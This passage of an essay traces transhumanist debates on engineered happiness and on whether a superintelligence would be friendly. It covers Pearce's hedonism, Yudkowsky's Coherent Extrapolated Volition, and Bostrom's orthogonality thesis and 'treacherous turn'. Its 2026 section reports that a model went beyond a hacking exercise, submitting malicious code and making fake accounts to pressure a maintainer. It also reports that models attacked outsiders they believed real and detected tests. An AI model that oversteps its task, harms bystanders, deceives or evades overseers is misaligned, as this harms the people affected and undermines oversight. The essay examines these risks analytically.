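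A dip in well-being might not be urgent enough to replace pain. Pain gives information, but it also interrupts whatever we are doing and makes us act. If Ruth puts her hand on a hot stove and drops from +95 to +75, she still feels better than anyone alive today, and she might leave her hand there. Pearce suggests that electronic implants could detect injury instead. They would presumably have to move her hand for her, or produce an urge to act that is as compelling as pain but not unpleasant. Nobody has shown that such an urge is possible.

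### Soma and the experience machine

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), citizens take a drug called soma whenever they feel bad, and it keeps them shallow and obedient. Pearce agrees that this society is terrible. But he argues that soma is a tranquilliser that makes up for empty lives, and that better-designed happiness could make people more curious, more loving and harder to control.

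This answers the complaint about shallowness, but Huxley also worried about who hands out the pills. In the 1995 manifesto, Pearce thought a future society might consider it cruel to re-create today's ordinary states of mind and outlaw it, and would presumably need "some form of neuro-architectural planning permission". *Wirehead Hedonism* expects births to require state approval once people stop ageing. Max More, who wanted parents to choose their children's genes with no government control, could hardly have accepted that. More recently Pearce has stressed freedom of choice, telling Vallinder that biological happiness might not be an obligation but should at least be an option. *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, an unsigned successor to the manifesto on his website, warns that governments might suppress the moods of dissidents and employers might demand cheerfulness. It calls for political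 safeguards but does not design any.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection about reality in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it was all really happening. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to actually do certain things and be a certain kind of person, which would mean that something besides experience matters to us.

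Defenders of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, answer that the refusal may reflect attachment to the life we already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students whether they would leave for reality if they learned that their present life was the simulation. When he told them only that their real life was quite different, nearly half chose to stay. Attachment to the familiar therefore seems to explain part of the intuition, but probably not all of it, since many students preferred an unknown reality to the only life they knew.

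People with a raised set-point could keep their existing values and projects and enjoy them far more, without entering the machine. Ruth would still play a real violin to real people. Pearce gave Vallinder the example of two friends, one who loves jazz and one who loves techno. After the enhancement, all music sounds better to both of them and their favourite kind sounds sublime, but they can still argue about which is superior.

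But Pearce does not think the machine would be a mistake. *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin, 2008) quotes him describing the union of engineered euphoria and mature virtual reality as "an awesomely good prospect". He suggested that advanced aliens might have found it so good that they never bothered to travel to other stars. So although Nozick's objection does not apply to the first stages of the programme, it applies fully to where Pearce thought it might lead.

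### Motivation and natural selection

Pearce argues that very happy people could still get things done. He points out that depression is what usually stops people from acting, while hyperthymic people tend to be energetic and productive. Drugs that raise dopamine also make animals explore more. This is decent evidence that a high set-point is compatible with an active life. It does not show that people would stay active if they always felt better than neutral, because today's happiest people can still feel pain, fear and grief when something goes badly wrong.

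Others say that people need suffering to build character. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* compares this view to earlier beliefs about physical pain. The city fathers of Zurich once banned anaesthesia because they thought God intended pain as a punishment, and in 1847 a New York medical journal reported a belief that surgery could not succeed without pain. Pearce expects the belief that emotional pain is necessary to look just as odd one day. The precedent shows that people can rationalise pain they cannot avoid, but not that they always do.

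Pearce's own argument against wireheading is based on natural selection. Wireheads would have no interest in raising children, so if everyone became one, humanity would die out. If only some people did, everyone else would eventually replace them.

Critics can make the same argument against gradients of bliss. Anxiety and discontent evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so contented people might gradually lose out to restless ones. Pearce replies that selection will work differently once parents choose their children's genes, because a gene will spread if parents like its effects. That may hold within a society where nearly all parents choose and most want cheerful children. It is less reassuring if some parents or countries choose driven and suspicious children to get ahead of the rest.

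### Matter arranged for pleasure

A human body uses a great deal of matter and energy for things other than pleasure. If pleasure is good and more is better, a consistent hedonist should apparently prefer to convert the body into whatever material produces the most pleasure per gram. Some hedonists call this hypothetical material utilitronium, and imagine a "utilitronium shockwave" that spreads through the universe and converts everything in its path.

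Pearce told Vallinder that a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, is arguably committed to this in the long run. One of his own two ways to avoid that commitment is prudence. He argues that uniform bliss could leave humanity permanently stagnant, so we should do nothing irrevocable until we understand the consequences, but this only postpones the conversion. In the 2007 talk he conceded that he might be dismissing wireheading too quickly, since robots could one day do all the unpleasant and boring work while people enjoyed perfect bliss.

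The other is negative utilitarianism, which requires only that no experience fall below zero and gives no urgency to maximising pleasure beyond that. It avoids the shockwave but weakens the reason to aim for +70, since a life that never fell below +1 would meet the requirement equally well. Rubin complained that Pearce's "premises are always drawing him back to a 'wirehead' future". That seems right about the premises that make pleasure valuable, but the ones that make suffering urgent lead to a world without pain that need not be ecstatic.

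### What the genetics shows

Twin studies support the idea of a partly inherited set-point. They compare identical twins, who share almost all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people. In 2015 the geneticist Meike Bartels combined the available studies and put the heritability of well-being at 36%. Other estimates are somewhat higher, and *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)* gives 40–50%. Heritability is the share of a population's differences in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. It does not limit how far the trait can rise. Height is much more heritable than happiness, yet people in many countries grew taller when they ate better.

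The genes are hard to find. A 2016 study of almost 300,000 people identified just three DNA variants associated with well-being. A much larger 2025 study of depression, which included 688,808 patients, found 697 variants. Each has a tiny effect, and together they predict only a few per cent of the differences in risk. Parents who choose the most promising of five or ten embryos would therefore gain little, as the 2026 manifesto concedes.

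Pearce is more hopeful about single genes. In 2026 he listed a dozen or so that scientists might modify to make unpleasant experience trivial, though he called the obstacles huge. Four of them (SLC6A4, BDNF, COMT and HTR2A) were among 18 genes that researchers had long suspected of influencing depression. When Richard Border and colleagues tested all 18 in very large samples in 2019, common variants in them were no more strongly associated with depression than variants in randomly chosen genes. This removes much of the reason for choosing these four, though rare or artificial changes to them could still have large effects.

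The best evidence on his side comes from Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose case Abdella Habib and colleagues reported in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in 2019. At 66 she had a hand operation that is normally very painful and needed almost no pain relief afterwards. She had often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin, and her wounds healed quickly. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, but she was also forgetful.

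The researchers found that Cameron had a common variant of the gene FAAH, which makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. She also had a small deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about twice the normal level of anandamide. Her son, who also has the deletion, reported some insensitivity to pain. In 2023 members of the same group showed in cells that the deletion reduces the activity of FAAH, but they also found changes in the activity of more than a thousand other genes in Cameron's cells, including some involved in mood and healing.

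Cameron worked as a teacher, raised a family and reached old age with very little pain or anxiety, so a human life can go well without much of either. One case is not enough to establish how often the same genetic changes would turn out well, or which of them made her cheerful. Attempts to copy the effect with drugs have failed so far. In a 2012 trial on people with arthritic knees, a drug that blocked nearly all FAAH activity relieved pain no better than a placebo. A different FAAH inhibitor killed a volunteer in France in 2016, probably because it affected other targets as well.

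Removing pain completely is dangerous. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues traced a total inability to feel pain in three Pakistani families to mutations in the gene SCN9A. The affected children had bitten their lips and tongues and broken bones without noticing. A boy who had performed in the street by putting knives through his arms died before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off a roof. Pearce told Vallinder that parents might use SCN9A to choose low sensitivity to pain, and expected them to avoid complete insensitivity until implants could replace pain. Cameron also failed to notice her burns. Her case does not confirm the idea of gradients of bliss, and the children's cases do not refute it, because nothing had replaced the missing pain signal in any of them.

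The tools have improved faster than the knowledge of what to do with them. In June 2026 *Nature* reported the first precise editing of human embryos with base editing, which changes single letters of DNA, and judged it far from ready for clinical use. The 2026 manifesto forecasts embryo selection for well-being by 2040, gene therapy to raise adults' set-points between 2040 and 2080, and centuries of work on wild animals. Pearce now wonders whether AI could help complete the project this century, though he fears that politics will prevent it. The current abstract of BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative* lists AI-assisted drug discovery among the methods and calls the project "ambitious, implausible, but technically feasible".

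### Pleasure alone, or many values

Other transhumanists share Pearce's wish to reduce suffering but deny that feelings are all that matters. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist and the best-known singularitarian, argued this in a 2007 essay, *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. He had once heard the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery, and told him he would never take them. Stock replied that the pills would be far more fun than doing the science, and Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to start for that very reason.

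Yudkowsky wants the discovery as well as the joy. In his view, a scientist who enjoys a false discovery is missing something, and so is one who makes a real discovery and feels nothing. He holds that some things have their full value only when both the event and the feeling are present, so we cannot measure the value of a life by adding up its feelings alone.

Pearce thinks we have this attachment to the outside world because evolution linked our feelings to food, mates, status and ideas. We believe those things are valuable in themselves, but in his view the value is in the feeling. In his 2025 posts he calls pleasure "the engine of meaning". But evolution produced pleasure too, so if an evolutionary origin discredits our concern for truth, it seems to discredit our concern for pleasure as well. Pearce needs a further argument that feelings are different, and he says that nobody can doubt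 that agony is bad while feeling it. That is persuasive about agony, but it does not show that nothing else has value.

Bostrom read the manifesto as a philosophy student in London and sent Pearce some incisive questions, and the two men later founded the World Transhumanist Association. His view is also plural, with happier moods as one part of posthuman life alongside longer lives, greater intellect and new senses. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable for you if, knowing it perfectly and thinking as clearly as possible, you would want to want it. Some posthuman values that we cannot yet imagine might meet this test. Pleasure does not necessarily come first, because an ideally informed person might care more about something else.

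In practice the two sides overlap a good deal. A pluralist can welcome a higher set-point, and Pearce insists that people can raise theirs without giving up other values. The two sides differ when happiness conflicts with other goods. Suppose an illness would leave a woman demented in five years but slightly happier, and nobody else would be worse off. A hedonist has to say that her life would improve. A pluralist can say that the extra happiness would not make up for losing her understanding, her memories and her projects. No finding about genes or brain chemistry could settle this, since both sides can agree on every fact about her brain.

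Bostrom returned to the question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he asks what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. Machines would do all the work, and do it better than people. Even shopping, exercise and raising children might lose their point if a machine could choose better presents, a pill could keep people fit and a robot could be a better parent. Bostrom warns against dismissing pleasure in such a world as a trivial consolation. He lists it first among the things that could still make life good, and thinks it would matter a great deal even if nothing else were left.

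He then adds rich and varied experience, activities people value for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and ties to other people and traditions. Chess has no practical point, but players can make a game matter by agreeing not to use a computer to find moves. Pearce could welcome all of these as sources of good feeling. But unlike Bostrom, who could count the music as a loss, he would have to say that Ruth lost nothing if a drug gave her the same feelings without the violin.

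## 1996 onward: whether a superintelligence would be friendly

The machines in Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* do all the work and still serve people. Singularitarians doubt that real machines that powerful would serve people by default, and they put this problem ahead of ageing, enhancement and happiness.

Their central idea is older than the transhumanist movement. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opened with the claim that humanity's survival depended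 on building one early, but in 1998 he wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He doubted that anyone could keep such a mind confined. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have years of its own time to devise advice that sounded helpful but would also set it free.

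### How fast an explosion could go

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he came across Vinge's remark that history would reach "a kind of singularity". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", in which he noted that computers were doubling in speed about every two years. If AIs running on those computers did the research to improve them, he reasoned, the research would speed up too. The first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computer speed would become infinite after four years. Physical limits would stop the process somewhere, but perhaps far beyond human intelligence.

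The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Later doublings might take more, because researchers find the easy improvements first. If each doubling needs *r* times as much thinking as the last, the whole series takes 4/(2 − *r*) years when *r* is below 2, and never finishes when *r* is 2 or more.

| Thinking needed, compared with the previous doubling | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
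|---|---|---|
| The same (*r* = 1) | 2, 1, 0.5 | explosion within 4 years |
| Half as much again (*r* = 1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | explosion within 8 years |
| Twice as much (*r* = 2) | 2, 2, 2 | steady growth |
| Three times as much (*r* = 3) | 2, 3, 4.5 | growth slows down |

Machines that improve themselves will not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Whether they do depends on what Yudkowsky later called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, the central problem of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Nobody had a good way to measure these returns in 1996, and a modest difference in them determines whether the result is a catastrophe within a decade or an ordinary industry.

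### From speed to safety

The young Yudkowsky wanted an intelligence explosion as soon as possible. In November 1996 he announced his essay in a message titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, and gave the essay's "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He thought humans did not know what was ultimately worth doing and that a much smarter mind would find out. *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) set out the technologies and money this would require and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

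He soon concluded that he had been wrong to suppose that a sufficiently powerful self-improving mind would work out what was right and then do it. A mind could understand everything people say about morality and have no motive to act on it. He later called his earlier belief a "huge philosophical blunder" made at sixteen, and said he did not admit there was a problem until he was twenty.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to design the missing motive. He used "Friendly AI" for a superintelligence whose goals remain good for humans even after it has rewritten its own code many times. But a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, including programmers who realise they made a mistake. He therefore wanted the machine to treat its programmers' statements about right and wrong as evidence about a goal it was still learning, so that it would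 have a reason to accept correction.

The institute's purpose changed along with Yudkowsky's views. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, he, Anna Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom had also come to rank safety above speed in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste".

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

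A machine that accepts correction still needs a goal. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that the goal should be to do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's volition is for box B. A machine that gave him box A would obey him without helping him. To find the volition of a whole species, a superintelligence would model people's minds and then work roughly as follows.

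1. It works out what people would want if they *knew more*. Suppose a woman opposes life extension because she pictures extra decades of frailty. If the treatment would in fact add healthy years, the machine asks what she would want if she knew that.
2. It works out what they would want if they *thought faster*, which covers thinking better as well. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see a simpler way after another week's thought.
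3. It works out what they would want if they *were more the people they wished they were*. Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Really he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the machine does not count the killing as part of his volition.
4. It lets the modelled people *grow up farther together*. People change their minds through argument and example, so a model of each person alone in a padded cell would give the wrong answer.
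5. It looks for wishes that agree. It weighs how strong and settled they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
6. It applies the procedure to itself. It asks which desires people would want it to count, and which program they would want it to run. If they would want a different program, it replaces itself. If they would want none, it shuts down.

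Yudkowsky also made it easier to forbid an action than to command one. Suppose our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill our lives with it. When the machine's predictions become too chaotic, it must call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

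The proposal is indirect because Yudkowsky distrusted lists of moral principles. He pictured human values as a sum of hundreds of components. Programmers who wrote ten commandments would at best capture ten of these, and the machine would ignore the rest. It might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He also thought programmers were "ordinary shmucks" with no right to a bigger vote than anyone else. Tarleton (2010), in a restatement also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, added that any project to program a single moral theory would immediately run into philosophical difficulties.

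Yudkowsky thought that trying to write the plan as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". An AI clever enough to model humanity would have to do the work, so somebody must first make a very capable AI safe without yet knowing what its final goals should be. He regarded that as the hard part, and the plan does not solve it.

Another problem, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is that human values may not converge. Pearce wants to end predation in nature, and many people find that idea monstrous. If both sides still disagreed after learning everything relevant, the machine would have no shared wish to act on. It would then presumably leave wild animals as they are, which is safe from a human point of view but gives Pearce's opponents what they want. The animals' own wishes would not count, because the procedure extrapolates only those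 of humankind.

Yudkowsky allowed that a machine starting from different definitions of volition could settle on different final ones, which would give the "ordinary shmucks" a great deal of influence after all. He would not trust a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He thought different rules applied to a superintelligence because it could predict Fred far better than any politician can, but Fred could not check the prediction.

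Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a procedure for finding out what people want with a description of a nice world to live in. He moved the rules about how much agreement to require into the description and warned that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

### Any goal, and similar plans

Bostrom gave the pessimistic view its standard form in a 2012 paper, "The Superintelligent Will", and expanded it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The view rests on two claims.

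Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A mind with any degree of that skill could use it to cure diseases or to count grains of sand.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost every final goal. A machine will usually be better able to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and gains more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

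Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips that ever exist. Some invented numbers can illustrate both claims. If the machine obeys its owners, it will make a billion clips before the factory closes. If it seizes the world's metal and energy, it will make a trillion. If it tries to seize them and fails, the owners will switch it off at once and it will make none. A revolt therefore gives a higher expected total whenever its chance of success is above one in a thousand.

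A weak version of the machine might have a one in 100,000 chance of a successful revolt. It could expect only 10 million clips from trying, so it works diligently. An improved version with a one in 100 chance could expect 10 billion, so it revolts. Its goal hasn't changed, and it doesn't hate anyone. It revolts because people can switch it off and because their bodies, farms and cities contain useful matter. Bostrom calls this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". If he is right, years of good conduct by a weak machine are poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

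Yudkowsky thought programmers could easily give an AI such a goal by accident, though nobody would choose it deliberately. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. One that pursued the signal from a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward, which would resemble the utilitronium shockwave without the pleasure.

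The paperclip example depends on the machine wanting as many clips as possible. A machine that wanted exactly a million would have much less to gain from conquering the world, although Bostrom replied that it might still use endless resources checking its count. The orthogonality thesis also does not by itself imply disaster, because it concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Most of the transhumanists who disagree with Yudkowsky focus on this gap.

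### Kurzweil's merger

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who popularized the singularity with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expects people to merge with their machines. He predicts human-level AI by 2029, devices that connect the brain to computers in the 2030s, and the singularity in 2045. He doesn't expect a war between humans and machines because he thinks they won't be separate sides. People already rely on computers for memory and calculation, and the new devices would bring them inside the skull. He also expects products people dislike to fail in the market at each step, so that the surviving machines will reflect human values.

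To protect anyone, Kurzweil's proposed merger of humans with AI would have to happen before a superintelligent program is built. Such a program needs only computers, while the merger needs safe devices in billions of living brains. Existing implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or produce speech, which is a long way from sharing thoughts with a superintelligence.

Merging human minds with AI might not protect people even if events happened in the right order. Someone would still have to choose the goals of the artificial part of each mind, and if that part did nearly all the thinking, its goals would probably prevail. Kurzweil himself conceded that there would be no absolute protection against a powerful AI.

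### Goertzel's "Scary Idea" and AI Nanny

In an October 2010 essay, Goertzel, who had been the Singularity Institute's director of research, criticized the institute's belief that building advanced AI without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race. He called this belief the "Scary Idea", complained that nobody had written down a careful argument for it, and reconstructed one from three claims: most possible minds would not care about humans, human values are so fragile that an AI that got them slightly wrong could be disastrous, and a self-improving AI might grow too fast for anyone to stop.

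Goertzel agreed that a mind picked at random would probably be unfriendly, but argued that people would instead design an AI somewhat like themselves, teach it and live with it. He also doubted that anyone could develop a theory of safe AI by reasoning alone. He thought researchers would need to experiment with early systems and learn from the results, as engineers do in other fields.

Yudkowsky had already answered the hope of teaching an AI morality in the 2004 essay. He argued that a moral lesson works on an attentive human student because the student already has human emotions, which supply everything the teacher leaves out. A machine might learn the lesson but lack the emotions. The teaching could fail if the machine's mind differed from ours in some way its teachers failed to notice, even if that mind was not random.

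Each side can now claim to have been partly right. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are plainly not random minds, and researchers have learned most of what they know about them by experiment, as Goertzel expected. But learning by experiment is safe only as long as people can survive the mistakes, and the institute feared a mistake that they would not survive.

Goertzel took that fear seriously enough to suggest, in a 2012 paper, that an "AI Nanny" could delay superintelligence. This machine would be somewhat more intelligent than humans and have access to worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. It would prevent disasters, work to abolish disease and scarcity, and stop anyone from building a more powerful AI too soon. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and would have to hand over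 power within 200 years.

The proposal would replace an unpredictable intelligence explosion with a long pause for study. But the Nanny would need stable, humane goals and a willingness to give up power, which are much the same properties that make Friendly AI hard to build. It would also be a world government with total surveillance, which early extropians would have strongly opposed. Goertzel said the idea deserved study but did not recommend it.

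### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Hanson doubted that one machine could ever get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in late 2008, and the institute collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom", which imitates the sound of something taking off, was their word for a rapid rise in an AI's abilities.

Hanson began with economic history. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people were foragers, that the economy doubled about every thousand years under farming, and that it has doubled about every 15 years under industry. He thought machine intelligence might cut that to between a week and a month, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. No single workshop took over the world during the industrial revolution, because inventions leaked out, rivals copied them, and every firm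 depended on thousands of others. Hanson expected AI to develop in the same way, through many small improvements that different groups would sell to one another.

Yudkowsky argued in response from evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains are built on much the same plan, yet humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not share in the benefits. To him this suggested that a few changes to a mind's design could matter more than any amount of trade. An AI that could rewrite its own design might make such changes one after another, within weeks, in a single laboratory. Hanson replied that the human advantage came largely from culture, which allowed people to accumulate and share discoveries, and that an isolated genius, human or artificial, would lack most of that benefit.

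AI development since then favours Hanson on one point. The leading models have come from several competing companies that use vast amounts of data and computing power, rather than from a small team with a brilliant insight. But Yudkowsky had in mind the stage when AI does most AI research, and this record doesn't settle how that stage will go.

In Hanson's picture, many machines of similar power that need one another have a reason to keep laws and property rights, and people who own shares could grow rich. But workers without assets would fare as badly as in his uploads scenario, and humans as a group could gradually lose control of the world without any single machine seizing it.

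### Pearce on understanding suffering

Pearce rejects the orthogonality thesis, at least for a mind that deserves to be called superintelligent. "The Biointelligence Explosion" (2012) argues that a paperclip maximiser would be a savant, brilliant at some tasks but ignorant of some of the most important facts, such as what agony is like. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would understand every other creature's experience as vividly as its own. Pearce thinks it could no more ignore a tortured animal than you could ignore your own hand in a fire, because anyone who fully grasps what agony is also grasps that it should stop.

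Pearce's view that understanding others' pain makes a mind kind has some support from human life, since people often become kinder when they imagine someone else's pain in detail. But a torturer may also understand pain very well and find the knowledge useful. Pearce would say that the torturer's understanding is incomplete, because a person who really shared the victim's agony would stop. That may be true, but it comes close to making concern for others part of the definition of understanding. A machine that planned better than any human and felt nothing would then lack understanding, but it could still kill everyone. Pearce also doubts that digital computers can be conscious, so his own view gives little reason to expect them to acquire this kind of understanding.

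A machine that cared about suffering might still be bad for us, since it might choose the utilitronium shockwave or painless extinction. Pearce opposes both, but his argument gives no assurance that a compassionate superintelligence would agree with him.

### Hughes on regulation

Hughes treated AI as one dangerous technology among several. In a 2007 paper on "potentially apocalyptic" technologies, he rejected Bill Joy's call to give them up and proposed regulating genetic, molecular and information technology globally, on the model of the agreements that control nuclear and biological weapons. Governments have partly controlled some very dangerous technologies for decades without solving any deep problem in philosophy, and inspectors do not have to settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Regulation would also let citizens, rather than a small institute in California, decide how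 much risk to accept.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology because anyone can copy software, while nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants. Regulators also tend to write good rules after accidents, and an accident with a superintelligence might leave no survivors to write them. Inspection turned out to be less of a problem than it seemed in 2007, because companies train the most capable models in huge data centres, and inspectors could find these and count the specialised chips inside.

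In 1996 Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as fast as possible. He now wants governments to prevent it, at least until people know far more, which brings him much closer to Hughes's methods. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding. They call for an international treaty to stop the work, and for international monitoring of any collection of more than eight of the best chips of 2024.

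Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on how engineers make modern AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception.

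The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the comparison is weak because evolution could not look ahead, whereas developers can test a model in many situations, correct it and try again. He also thought the book relied on a sudden jump in ability without arguing for it properly. Goertzel repeated his earlier argument that we can infer little about the minds people will build and teach from the possibility of a clever mind with alien goals. Some transhumanists also dispute the aim. Bostrom asked in a 2026 paper how much risk longer lives would justify, and AI successionists would let machines replace humanity.

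### Evidence from real models in 2026

One test bears directly on whether training produces the goals that developers intend. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left its internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, which AISI (2026) describes, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

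The model had called these people "personas" in its written reasoning, so it may have mistaken them for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, examined this explanation using 100 simulated scenarios in which a model could attack outsiders who had nothing to do with its task. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

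This counts against the hope that a model that has learned human morality from human writing will reliably act on it. It weakens Goertzel's optimism about teaching, though it supports his view that researchers learn most from experiments. It is less relevant to instrumental convergence. Nobody had told the model to use fake accounts, but it was pursuing a task that its testers had set. Attacking a bystander to win an exercise is different from resisting shutdown or gathering power for a goal of one's own.

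The finding neither supports nor refutes the orthogonality thesis, which is about all possible minds and so is consistent with both good and bad behaviour in any one model. Pearce can argue that the machine's conduct does not test his claim, because a machine without feelings has never understood harm in his sense. No experiment on a hacking task can show whether human values would converge, or whether people will one day merge with machines.

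Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the independent AI evaluation organisation METR, examined Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

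That is close to what we would expect from Bostrom's argument. A weak paperclip maximiser and a weak Friendly AI would both behave well most of the time, so if a model is safe because it is weak, we learn little about stronger models. Such safety also does not show that the models have hidden goals. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

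Anthropic acknowledges some of the same limits. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibilities that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that they detect tests more often than it thinks. In its *System Card* (2026) for two later configurations of its model, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

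METR has also studied whether AI could automate AI research, which bears on the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over an intelligence explosion. METR (2026) tested the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

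Progress towards automation makes the feedback loop in Yudkowsky's calculation more realistic. But *r* can't be inferred from that progress, because each improvement could still be much harder than the last even if AI did all the research. The best evidence on how quickly improvements get harder is probably inside the companies. METR saw much of it for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because it said the material could help other developers go faster. Even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who saw the evidence were very unsure how to combine it.

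## 1998 to 2009: democratic control of enhancement and the World Transhumanist Association

Until the late 1990s, most people discovered organised transhumanism through the extropians, and so were introduced to extropian politics too. Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 (Hughes dates it to 1997) as a home for transhumanists of every political view. They also wanted universities to take the subject seriously, which meant overcoming the reputation for cultishness that earlier groups had among some critics. The association soon had its own scholarly journal.

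Some Europeans wanted a change. Hughes quotes Max Rasmussen's report on a 1999 conference, in which Rasmussen was glad that the programme opened with a "bleeding heart humanist socialist" and found the discussions more refined than those on the extropian list. But the two groups never broke off relations. Max More contributed to the WTA's founding documents, and his institute became an affiliate, although relations were tense at first.

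### The Declaration and the Extropian Principles

Bostrom and several dozen collaborators began writing the Transhumanist Declaration in 1998. Extropians could accept its first four clauses, which say that technology will radically change human life, that people should study the changes, that openness works better than bans, and that everyone has a moral right to use technology to extend their own capacities. The last three clauses differ from extropian views.

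| Subject | Extropian Principles (1996) | Transhumanist Declaration (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Urge care with powerful technologies but oppose holding them back | Clause 5: needless bans would be tragic, and so would extinction through a technological disaster or war |
| Public decisions | Prefer voluntary cooperation and markets to central command | Clause 6: people need forums for rational debate and a social order that can carry out responsible decisions |
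| Whose well-being counts | Recommend benevolence towards people who respect extropians' rights | Clause 7: that of all sentient beings, including animals and any sentient machines |
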